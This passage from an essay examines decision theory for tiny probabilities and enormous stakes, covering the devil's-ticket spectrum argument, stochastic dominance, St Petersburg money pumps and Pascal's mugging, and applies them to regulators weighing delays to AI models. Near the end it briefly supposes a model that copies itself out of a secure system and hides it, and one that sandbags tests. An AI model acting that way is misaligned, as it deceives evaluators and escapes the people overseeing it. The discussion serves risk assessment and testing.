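The simplest argument comes from Beckstead and Thomas (2023). In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, they imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and you accept, as almost anyone would. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, or about 0.998, and you accept again, because a life ten times as long seems well worth a 0.1% lower chance. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less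 than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

Each swap looked like an improvement. If a series of improvements always ends in something better than where it started, then the last ticket is better than the first, and you were right to exchange a sure year for almost certain death. That assumption is called transitivity, and the whole argument is called the spectrum argument.

We can build the same chain out of losses. Start with the certain loss of 1,000 lives, and at each step multiply the loss by ten and the probability by 0.999:

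| Steps | Lives lost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 13 | 10^16 | 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,003 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,003 | One in 22,000 |
| 29,919 | 10^29,922 | Just under one in ten trillion |

A 99.9% chance of losing 10,000 lives is surely worse than losing 1,000 for certain, and every later step likewise makes the loss much larger and slightly less likely. If each step makes things worse, we should accept 1,000 certain deaths to avoid the risk in the bottom row.

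This argument helps the reviewer less than it seems to. The chain reaches 10^16 lives after only 13 steps, when the loss is still almost certain. By the time the probability falls to one in ten trillion (10^-13), the number of lives is about 30,000 digits long. A cutoff of 10^-13 with 10^16 lives at stake would be justified only if each tenfold rise in the loss made up for a tenfold fall in the probability. Few people would find that trade obvious unless they already accepted expected value reasoning.

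### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond to the devil, whatever theory of risk one holds:

- **Recklessness** is nearly the same as positive fanaticism. Any sure payoff, however good, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of some vast enough payoff.
- **Timidity** means that at some point a slight fall in the probability of a payoff matters more than any increase in its size, however strictly we define "slight".
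- **Non-transitivity** means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability, so the devil can always find another attractive swap. A finite number of these slight falls leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the final long shot must be better than the sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

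A parallel result holds for losses. A timid person might think a 5% chance of one disaster is at least as bad as a 4.995% chance of another that would kill a trillion times as many people, or any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially hard to defend for losses, since further years of suffering do not seem less bad as they accumulate.

Giving up transitivity has its own problems. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with C, they would pay a cent to swap it for B, another to swap B for A and a third to swap A for C. They would then have C again but be three cents poorer.

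The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) doubts that we need to choose a theory at all. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, he argues that we can set formal decision theory aside when it gives bad results, just as people have done without it for almost all of history. This is a fair answer to someone who accepts recklessness only because a formula requires it. But a regulator who has never heard of decision theory still has to accept or refuse each of the devil's swaps, and a consistent set of answers will fit one of the three descriptions. Schwitzgebel can say that timidity is not irrational when the numbers are this large, but that would defend timidity rather than avoid the trilemma.

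Suppose you would never give up the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more, no matter how many more. Wilkinson asks whether you would give up the certainty of saving one life for such a chance, if it could save enough people.

If you would, then multiplying every number of lives by 1,000 changes your answer, although the two choices have the same structure. Wilkinson thinks this is absurd if every life has equal value. If you would not, then you can never prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of anything to even the most trivial sure benefit. If you then raise the probability from one in a trillion to certainty in steps as small as you like, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no benefit at the lower one, not even 10^100 lives, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

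A change of answer is easier to accept than such a sudden jump. Tarsney thinks it can be reasonable to care whether the world reaches some overall level of value, such as that of a long and flourishing civilisation. Someone with that aim would gamble more freely with small amounts of value than with amounts large enough to decide whether the world reaches that level.

### Decisions that turn on distant history

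Other arguments are meant to show that people who reject fanaticism must let remote events affect their choices, even events they cannot influence. The online guide *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains one of them with a planet 500 light years away. Here is a smaller version.

Suppose you can either save one person for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving five. The gamble succeeds if the first of four equally likely theories of physics is true. The number of happy people on a distant planet also depends on which theory is true, but not on anything you do.

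| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Theory 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by the safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives saved by the risky option | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Happy people on the distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the risky option | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If we count the planet, the safe option gives an equal chance of 1, 2, 3 or 4 lives, and the risky option an equal chance of 1, 2, 3 or 5. The risky option is at least as likely to reach any given total and more likely to reach five, so it stochastically dominates the safe option. Even people who reject expected value nearly always accept that a dominant option is better.

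But the planet is the same whatever you choose, so it seems we should be able to leave it out of the comparison. Russell calls this principle Separability. If it holds, the risky option is also better when we consider only the lives you could save.

The argument works for any number of theories, so it also applies to chances far smaller than one in four. With a trillion theories, and a planet that might hold anything from zero to a trillion minus one people, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a trillion and one lives is better than saving one life for certain. This is far more useful to the reviewer than the devil's chain because it supports very nearly the same trade-off between lives and probability as expected value does, without relying on expected value.

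To resist this argument, someone who accepts stochastic dominance must say that the better option depends on what they believe about the planet. In the table, the same unknown fact settles both the gamble and the planet's population. Wilkinson uses a result of Tarsney's to show that this connection isn't necessary, which extends the problem to beliefs about history. If you are uncertain enough about how much value there was in ancient Egypt, and give enough probability to extremely good and extremely bad totals, adding that uncertainty to both options can make the risky one stochastically dominant.

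Suppose you are instead uncertain about how well the people of the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation lived, and that years of archaeology could tell you exactly. If you reject fanaticism, you know that you will judge the risky option no better than the safe one, whatever the archaeologists find. Yet until they find it, stochastic dominance requires you to judge the risky option better. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational, since you already know what you would think if you knew more.

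Wilkinson grants that we may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out the extreme uncertainty the argument needs. The example in the table with four theories works without that uncertainty, but only if the planet's population matches up with the gamble in a very particular way.

### What is best for each person?

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk argues from each individual's chances. In the paper's example, a volcano threatens two islands, one with a single inhabitant and the other with four, and you have the only rescue boat. You can certainly reach the single inhabitant, but the sea around the other island is calm enough to cross only a third of the time.

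Suppose first that you have lost the list of who is on which island, so each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If you go to the small island, each person has a 1/5 chance of survival, or 3/15. If you go to the large island, each person has a 4/5 chance of being there and you have a 1/3 chance of reaching it, so each has a 4/15 chance of survival. Going to the large island is better for each of the five, so it seems better overall.

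Then you find the list and learn only who the people are. Going to the small island would still save one person for certain, and going to the large one would still give a one-in-three chance of saving four. If it does not matter who is saved, the large island must remain the better choice.

The same steps work for any numbers. With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, each person's chance of being saved is n/(n + m) if you go to the small island and pm/(n + m) if you go to the large one. Going to the large island is better whenever pm is greater than n, meaning that it saves more people in expectation. With 1,000 patients on the small island and eight billion people on the large one, the large island is better if p is above one in eight million, which is the cutoff the earlier formula gave for people now alive.

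This argument might persuade even someone who thinks that individuals may ignore very small chances. For each person on the islands, the options differ only in the chance of survival, so nobody has to weigh a small chance against a large benefit.

The argument is harder to apply to future people, because extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Tarsney sets out a version that covers them, using a principle called Anteriority. Under this principle, two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of the same lives, including the same chance of not existing.

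Suppose that 2,000 extra people with happy lives would be worth more than some sure good. A lottery has a million tickets, and each ticket would bring a different group of 2,000 people into existence. Whichever ticket comes up, the result is better than the sure good, so the lottery is better too. In a second lottery, ticket number one creates all million groups and the other tickets create nobody. Each possible person still has a one-in-a-million chance of the same happy life, so by Anteriority the second lottery is just as good as the first. A one-in-a-million chance of two billion happy people, and otherwise nothing, is therefore better than the sure good. With more tickets, we can make the chance as small as we like.

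Tarsney rejects Anteriority, partly because of a case in which a black hole will destroy the Earth in 50 years. Humanity has time to build only one starship and must choose between two designs. Design 1 works only if a certain theory of physics is true, on which the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. Design 2 works only if a rival theory is true, on which we are probably alone. The theories are equally likely, and the choice makes no difference to any individual's chances.

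Anteriority implies that the designs are equally good, but Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to prefer Design 2, and even to pay extra for it, because intelligent life would then very likely survive somewhere. Design 1 would save us only in a universe that already had plenty of other intelligent life. The lottery argument requires us to ignore this kind of difference, since it moves from a lottery that always creates somebody to one that almost always creates nobody.

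Tarsney also doubts that there is a morally important fact about whether a person in one possible future is the same individual as a person in another. This doubt is more convincing for people who may never exist than for Kowalczyk's islanders, who are alive and named on a list. So the argument from individual chances supports a cutoff of one in eight million for the present population better than it supports a cutoff of 10^-13 for 10^16 future lives.

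### How far can we trust intuition?

The most common objection to fanaticism is that it is unbelievable. Tarsney asks us to imagine that all sentient life on Earth is guaranteed hundreds of millions of years of prosperity, justice and happiness. We could exchange this guarantee for a one-in-10^100 chance of an even better future, but if the gamble failed, all life would be destroyed immediately. A fanatic has to say that we ought to gamble if the better future would be good enough.

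Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In other experiments, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat 1% as zero, we should not expect them to judge a chance of one in a trillion well.

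These experiments show that people neglect small chances that they ought to take seriously. They are less helpful against Tarsney's example, where we also object that the gamble would almost certainly end all life. We can see that without understanding the number 10^-100.

### Games without a largest prize

A more formal objection begins with the St Petersburg game, which mathematicians have discussed since the 18th century. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first flip, the game saves two lives, on the second flip four, on the third eight, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is

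1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Every possible result is finite, however, so someone who maximises expected value must prefer playing the game to any result that the game could have.

Russell uses games like this against the argument from the distant planet. Let W be the standard game, and let X and Y be games that save one life fewer than W with the same probability, so 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is clearly better than both X and Y. By Separability, playing W both here and on the distant planet must be better than playing X here and Y there.

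But we can link the games by flipping one extra coin. If it lands heads, X saves one life, and Y saves twice as many lives as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y change places. Each of them still saves one life half the time, three lives a quarter of the time, and so on, as it should. The results are:

| Extra coin, and flip on which W ends | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
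|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W here and W there | 2 + 2 | 4 + 4 | 8 + 8 | 2 + 2 | 4 + 4 | 8 + 8 |
| X here and Y there | 1 + 3 | 1 + 7 | 1 + 15 | 3 + 1 | 7 + 1 | 15 + 1 |

The totals are the same in every column, and would stay the same if the table continued forever, so the supposedly better pair of games is no better. If only the number of happy lives matters, Separability and stochastic dominance cannot both be true.

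Russell keeps stochastic dominance and concludes that we should be much less confident in Separability. A defender of fanaticism can say that Separability still holds when there are finitely many possible results, as with the four theories. Russell agrees that this restricted principle is consistent and still leads to fanaticism. But it is hard to see what would justify the restriction. Separability was attractive because events we cannot affect seemed irrelevant, and that reason does not depend on how many results are possible.

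Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument has a similar problem. It assumes that one option cannot be better than another if we know we would not think it better after learning more. Russell proves that this assumption, together with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false. But Russell does not claim to have refuted fanaticism, and thinks it is premature to be confident of any view in this area.

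Kowalczyk's premises also conflict when infinitely many people might exist. Kowalczyk replies with an analogy to counting. There seem to be fewer square numbers than whole numbers, because many whole numbers are not squares. Yet we can pair every whole number with its own square and have none left over, which suggests that there are equally many. Both ways of comparing sizes work for finite collections, and mathematicians still trusted them there after finding that they conflict for infinite ones. Perhaps "better" is like "more numerous", with a clear meaning in finite cases and several possible extensions to infinite ones. If so, the conflict is no reason to doubt the rescue argument when the number of people is finite.

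### How a fanatic ends up worse off for certain

The St Petersburg game also leads to a money pump, a series of choices in which someone follows their own preferences and ends up with less than they could have had. The following version adapts one of Tarsney's. Three games save different numbers of lives:

| Flip on which the first heads appears | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
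| Green | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Blue | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | … |
| Blue Plus | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | … |

Blue and Blue Plus use the same blue coin, and Green uses a separate green one. You have to choose between Blue and Blue Plus. If you choose Blue, the result stands. If you choose Blue Plus, you see the result and can then give it up to play Green instead.

Suppose you choose Blue Plus and it would save 32 lives. Green has infinite expected value, so you give up the 32 lives and play Green. You would do the same for a million lives or a trillion, because every possible result of Blue Plus is finite.

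You can foresee that if you choose Blue Plus, you will end up playing Green, so your real choice is between Blue and Green. You choose Blue because it saves twice as many lives as Green with the same probabilities. But if you had chosen Blue Plus and kept the result, you would have saved twice as many lives as with Blue, however the blue coin landed. By acting on your preferences throughout, you are certain to save half as many people as you could have.

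A fanatic who never calculates an expected value has the same problem. For any prize, the fanatic must accept that some other prize is so good that a tiny chance of it is better than getting the first for sure. We can combine such prizes into a game that the fanatic prefers to every prize they could win in it. We can construct a similar game for the negative fanatic by using ever larger losses instead of prizes.

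One way out is to decide at the start to keep whatever Blue Plus gives you, and stick to that. Tarsney objects that you will prefer to play Green when the time comes, and that it is unclear why an earlier decision should override a preference you still think rational. Tarsney thinks the fanatic would do better to accept the unwelcome but coherent conclusion that, when there are infinitely many possible results, a rational person may sometimes have to make a choice that is sure to turn out worse.

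This money pump works only if the stakes can always get larger, so it cannot be used against a reviewer who sets them at 10^16 lives and never raises them. It is a problem for the general claim that some loss is always large enough, and for longtermists who go from 10^16 lives to 10^52 and then to futures with no upper limit. Russell thinks we cannot dismiss those futures as mere puzzles, because for all we know the universe could turn out in infinitely many ways, some of them extremely good or extremely bad.

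### Can a regulator reject 10^-13 on intuition alone?

Fanatics have to confine some very natural principles to finite cases and accept that rational people can knowingly do worse than they might have. They also have to take Tarsney's gamble with all life on Earth if the prize is good enough. Their opponents have to be timid or give up transitivity. If they keep stochastic dominance, their choice of whom to save must also depend on a planet they cannot affect, even when there are only finitely many possible results. Tarsney concludes that people can rationally hold a range of attitudes between the extremes.

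A regulator may well be right to reject a cutoff of 10^-13. None of the arguments for fanaticism is decisive, and the devil's chain does not support that figure even if it succeeds. But the feeling that the cutoff is absurd is not enough to reject it, because many people feel the same way about risks of 1%, and a 1% chance that a model would kill everyone now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The regulator needs a reason to dismiss a risk of one in ten trillion that does not also apply to a risk of one in a hundred.

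Kowalczyk suggests that even a fanatic could distrust estimates of tiny probabilities, because the reason for distrust doesn't depend on how much such probabilities should count. Suppose a reliable expert estimates that your donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives in expectation. If that estimate could be off by just 1 in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the true expected value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, so you cannot tell whether donating is better than saving one life for certain.

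The regulator might instead think that people who may never exist have no claim on us, which would return the cutoff to about one in eight million. Or they might think that restricting a safe model could itself deprive humanity of its future, which gave a cutoff of one in 100,000 on the earlier assumptions. Each reason justifies rejecting 10^-13, but they lead to different cutoffs, and the intuition that 10^-13 is absurd does not help the regulator choose between them.

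## Is the argument from astronomical stakes a Pascal's mugging?

Even an honest expert's estimate of a tiny probability can be too rough to act on. The risk of being misled is greater in a Pascal's mugging, where the figures come from someone who wants something and can choose how much to promise. The name refers to the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that the chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God, though a Pascal's mugging doesn't require an infinite reward.

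### How a promise outgrows the doubt

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks a fictional Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of that, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents instead. Pascal still refuses because he finds larger promises less credible. He thinks such a man is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100.

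The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day of life and thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. The mugger therefore offers him 10^18 extra happy days for the wallet. The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 days, against a loss of one, so Pascal hands it over.

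Pascal's mistake may have been to assign a single probability to every possible promise before hearing the one on offer. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) compares this to a game in which you name a number n, your opponent then names a number m, and your opponent wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. Your opponent can always win by naming a number larger than n.

An earlier version of the story shows that going second doesn't always help. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are notation for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and a fourth arrow makes the number incomparably larger.

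Yudkowsky starts from a standard way of assigning probabilities before seeing any evidence. More complex hypotheses are treated as less likely, and a hypothesis's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra binary digit, or bit, halves the probability, so 20 extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely. But adding an arrow takes only a few bits and makes the number vastly larger. A listener who hears the number and then lowers the probability to match the added complexity still has to pay. Yudkowsky worried that someone might build an AI that reasoned this way, and that such threats would override everything else in its calculations.

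Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, is not troubled by stakes as small as Bostrom's 10^18, because he would put the probability that a stranger has magical powers below 10^-18. He thinks ordinary reasoning can cope with stakes up to about 10^80, the number of atoms within range of our telescopes. The estimates of 10^16 and 10^52 future lives are both far below that. He regrets that people now use his phrase "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal to high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. Still, 10^52 lives were enough to outweigh everything else in the earlier calculation, so keeping below 10^80 does not remove the practical difficulty.

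### What a mugger adds to a long shot

Fanaticism is a problem even when everyone is honest and the odds are known. A Pascal's mugging also involves someone who chooses how large a payoff to claim and gains if we believe the claim.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek uses two cases to separate the two problems. In one, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension if you give him your pocket change. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. For the same pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Even if both offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would refuse the man but pay the warlord, and expects many people to feel the same.

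Both offers are unlikely to succeed, so a low probability cannot be what is wrong with the man's offer. Snow in Los Angeles would be a surprise, but if the spell worked, we would have to abandon our best understanding of the world. Kaczmarek proposes that we may ignore outcomes that are possible only on accounts of the world that we scarcely believe. A fanatic can accept this rule, pay the warlord, and refuse the man however many lives he adds to the offer. The rule does not protect against ordinary lies, since the warlord might throw the medicine into the sea whether or not it snows.

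Some outcomes that sound absurd must still be taken seriously. Kaczmarek imagines a home-made device that would destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is. Someone who thinks the theories equally likely should not switch it on. For anyone who gives real credence to the idea that machines could escape human control, extinction through AI resembles the device more than the spell, because it would break no law of nature. Someone who finds that idea incredible could ignore the outcome under the same rule, so people who disagree about AI will also disagree about whether the rule applies.

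### Should doubt grow with the promise?

Pascal could resist the mugger as long as the probability he gave to a promised reward fell roughly in proportion to its size. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) have him try this again with a formula. He puts the chance of receiving x days of bliss at one in 10^6 × (x + 1,000). Multiplying that chance by x always gives less than a millionth of a day, so no promise is worth giving up his wallet.

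The mugger then says that whenever he promises x days, 2^x silent colleagues are promising the same. If x is 100, the expected reward rises to about 10^23 days. Even if Pascal gives the colleagues only a one in 10^18 chance of existing, the expected reward is still more than 100,000 days. Pascal could switch to a formula that falls faster as x grows, but his only reason would be that he disliked the answer.

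The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason for doubt to grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. If one person controls the fate of N others, very few people can be in that position, so the probability that you are that person should start at about 1/N. Multiplying that probability by N lives cancels the N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

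After the cancellation, the expected benefit is still one life, which is a bargain for five dollars, so Yudkowsky also keeps the complexity penalty. More seriously, the leverage penalty makes evidence almost useless. Suppose the mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, and then tears a burning hole in the sky. Nothing a person could see in a lifetime would overcome odds of a googolplex to one. The listener would also have to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that we could have a googolplex of descendants.

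Yudkowsky considers a partial solution. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the expected benefit rises from one life to a billion, and the listener pays while still almost certain that the mugger is lying. He finds this state of mind unsatisfactory but knows of no better rule.

Critics also see the penalty as motivated reasoning, because we seem to be choosing our beliefs to avoid paying the mugger. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that we also cannot prove that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, but we assume it because otherwise we could learn nothing from experience. A commenter answers that plenty of stranger assumptions would also let us learn, so usefulness alone is a weak reason to prefer this one.

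The penalty is mild when applied to estimates of future lives. If 10^16 people are still to come and about 120 billion have been born so far, roughly one person in 80,000 lives as early as we do, and today's date is enough to show that we are among them. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a future of 10^80 centuries of life. The odds against being an early human are then about 10^68 to one, and ordinary experience still provides enough evidence to overcome them.

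But the calendar date would be the same if humanity were about to die out, so it isn't evidence about whether those 10^16 people will ever live. Someone who kept the penalty for that reason would have an argument against every estimate of a long future, regardless of the test results for a particular AI model.

### Could an opposite possibility cancel the offer?

Hiller and Hasan prefer to reply that, for all Pascal knows, a second stranger will give him 10^18 happy days because he refused the first. The mugger draws attention to one remote possibility and leaves out the opposite one, but the two cancel out if Pascal has no reason to think either more likely. The demand also makes the mugger's claim less believable, since anyone with such powers would have little need for Pascal's money.

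Yudkowsky objects that two such possibilities would almost never balance exactly. Suppose the chance of the reward is 10^-16 if Pascal pays and 0.9 × 10^-16 if he refuses. The difference is 10^-17, so with 10^18 days on offer, paying still gains him ten days in expectation. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no grounds for thinking that the balance favours paying. Their reply is convincing in the mugger's case, but less so when there is some evidence on one side.

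In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour builds a mugging from the literature on existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will end humanity. The stranger says that the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines and needs £2 more to keep the power on, so the descendant must buy him a pint. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion for the whole story. With 10^16 future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. When he objects that humanity will almost certainly go extinct later anyway, the expected number of lives saved falls to a tenth, which is still a good return on £2.

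The stranger then explains that every action carries some risk of this kind. Driving to one shop might cause a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might put a future leader in an angry mood, and he proposes to treat the two risks as equal. The stranger replies that having a story for each side doesn't make the stories equally likely, and that with stakes this large, even the smallest difference in probability determines the choice. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of Balfour's risks cancel out.

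A reviewer of AI models faces a similar pair of possibilities, since restricting a model can also give a careless rival the lead. Without evidence about the model or the rival, the reviewer is in much the same position as Pascal choosing a shop, but a test result can give the reviewer a reason to favor one option.

### Refusing on principle, and allowing for mistakes

A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* gives a practical reason to keep the five dollars. If you pay whenever the stakes sound large enough, anyone can control you by naming large numbers, and people will learn that this works on you.

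This is good advice for regulators. If an agency halted every model that someone described as a threat to 10^16 lives, developers could stop their rivals by making the accusation. Demanding evidence removes that temptation. But the harm from a reputation for paying is finite, so a mugger can promise enough to outweigh it. If paying once would attract 1,000 more muggers, each of whom takes a wallet worth one day, the first can offer 10^20 days. At Pascal's odds, that offer is worth 10,000 days, more than the later muggers would take. A reputation for refusing is also useless against dangers that nobody creates on purpose, such as asteroids, which don't become more likely when we spend money on telescopes to detect them.

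Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's dialogue by having a friend advise Pascal to allow for his own mistakes. Suppose that half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and the other half a 10^-20 chance. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so his estimate is only a guess between the two figures, and the true chance averages about 5 × 10^-17 whichever he guesses. Each mugger asks for his estimate and then offers a reward that seems to be worth one and a half wallets:

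| Pascal's estimate | Happy days offered | Value by his estimate | Value after allowing for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1.5 days | 0.75 days |
| 10^-20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.5 days | About 7,500 days |

Pascal should plan to refuse the first offer and accept the second, so he will pay the muggers who seem least honest to him. He isn't safe from the others either. If a mugger makes the offer seem worth 100 wallets, it is worth about 50 days even in the top row. Any allowance Pascal makes for error is finite, so a large enough promise will exceed it.

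Russell's advice is more useful when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose the true chance of some outcome is 10^-15, and a reviewer is equally likely to estimate 10^-16, 10^-15 or 10^-14. The average estimate is 3.7 × 10^-15, nearly four times too high. People who compare a speculative project with a well-understood one, such as malaria nets, should therefore often lower the speculative figure. A reviewer who guesses that a model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending humanity has the same reason to lower that guess. But a surprisingly low estimate may need to be raised, as in the bottom row.

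### Does a high risk of catastrophe settle the matter?

Many people who worry about AI reply that they are not relying on tiny probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, reports asking people in AI safety how likely human extinction is within ten years. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and none gave a figure like one in a sextillion and then appealed to the size of the future. The post's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of Americans in prison or jail at any one time. Others doubt all such forecasts, but few would call a 1% chance negligible.

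But the chance of making a difference can still be tiny, as Tarsney pointed out. One commenter on the post, who works in AI safety, suggests that a typical person may have almost no influence on a substantial risk.

When we decide whether to act against a catastrophe, the relevant probability is the chance that acting would make a difference, not the chance that the catastrophe will happen. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger offers to deflect it by magic in return for your wallet. You should still keep your wallet, because there is almost no chance that paying him would make a difference.

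If 10,000 people each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, together they reduce it by one percentage point. If each of them dismissed their own part as a mugging, none of that reduction would happen. Hiller and Hasan give a similar example. The chance that the mugger will knock Pascal out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but Pascal should still step back, because doing so lowers the chance in every one of those instants.

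But harms also add up, as they did for the reviewer who let a billion patients die by restricting a million almost certainly harmless models. The contributions must also all reduce the risk, and people who work on AI safety disagree about which projects reduce it and which increase it.

A government that sets rules for every large developer might plausibly change the risk by a percentage point, which no single donor or employee could expect to do. But its decision about one model may change the risk very little.

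A one-in-a-million difference can also be worth acting on. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure hardly ever causes a fatal crash, yet airline pilots practise for one throughout their careers. Astronomers search for asteroids even though the chance of a planet-killing impact is roughly one in a million to one in ten million per century. In a close election with ten million voters, a single vote has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, and few people consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging.

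These examples make it hard to dismiss a difference of one in a million just because it is small. But engineers can estimate such risks from millions of flights a year, and astronomers can estimate them by counting craters and measuring orbits, while someone who says that delaying an AI model would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million is usually multiplying guesses. Aviation precautions also apply to so many flights that one preventing a single crash per million flights will save people every year.

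### How much difference does one delay make?

Suppose a reviewer thinks that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and must decide whether to delay one model for six months. With invented figures, the calculation might go like this:

| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI would cause extinction if nobody delayed this model | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| This model would be the cause, rather than some other | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
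| Six months would be enough to find and fix the fault | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| No other model would then cause extinction anyway | 10% | 1 in a million |

The delay has a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference, which is 100,000 times smaller than the reviewer's starting figure. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the delay saves 8,000 lives in expectation. That is more than the 1,000 patients who would die waiting for a safe model in the earlier example.

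The reviewer also has to subtract the chance that the delay itself leads to extinction. In the earlier example this chance was one in a million, which would cancel the benefit and leave only the 1,000 deaths. If it is one in ten million, the delay still saves 7,200 lives in expectation, before subtracting those deaths. Counting future lives as well would not show which risk is larger.

Each of the last three guesses in the table could be ten times too high or too low, so the true difference might be anything from one in a billion to one in a thousand. A better forecast for AI in general would do little to narrow this range, since even raising the forecast from 10% to 50% would make the difference only five times larger.

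Evidence about the model can matter far more. Suppose testers find that it can copy itself out of a secure system and hide what it has done. If this raises the chance that this model would cause extinction from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the delay now reduces the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, which is 100 times the risk from delaying, even if that risk is one in a million. The reviewer could then justify the delay without mentioning future generations, because it would save, in expectation, almost 800,000 people now alive.

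### Which threshold decisions resemble a mugging?

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* contrasts two ways of arguing from a small chance of a terrible result. The first is to give a good reason to believe that an action has a particular small chance of leading to that result. The second is to say that nobody can rule the result out, so its probability surely can't be all that low.

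A regulator is in Pascal's position when an advocate takes the second approach and asserts that 10^16 lives are at stake, without offering a test result or explaining how the model would cause the harm. The same argument would justify restricting a chess program. A developer who says that any delay might deprive humanity of the galaxy is making the same kind of argument against restriction, and stands to make money if believed.

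Most longtermists are not muggers in the full sense, because they generally believe what they say, and Bostrom published his large estimates years before AI companies adopted capability thresholds. But suppose an advocate starts with 10^16 lives, hears Thorstad's reasons for cutting that to a tenth of a life, and switches to 10^52. The advocate has then raised the stakes because the listener expressed doubt, as Pascal's mugger does.

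When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, it judged that a particular model had a particular ability, and its tests could have shown otherwise, so the decision was nothing like a Pascal's mugging. The same is true of a rule that developers must check whether a model helps novices make pathogens. Even if almost every model passes, what happens next depends on what the testers find.

A model that passes every test but might be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) is a harder case. Researchers understand how a model could do this, so the suspicion is not outlandish in Kaczmarek's sense. But if clean results cannot reduce the suspicion and the reviewer counts 10^16 future lives, the size of the future determines the decision before testing begins. The reviewer needs a test that a deceptive model would probably fail, such as one that uses further training to bring out hidden abilities.

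## Does putting a limit on utility solve the problem?

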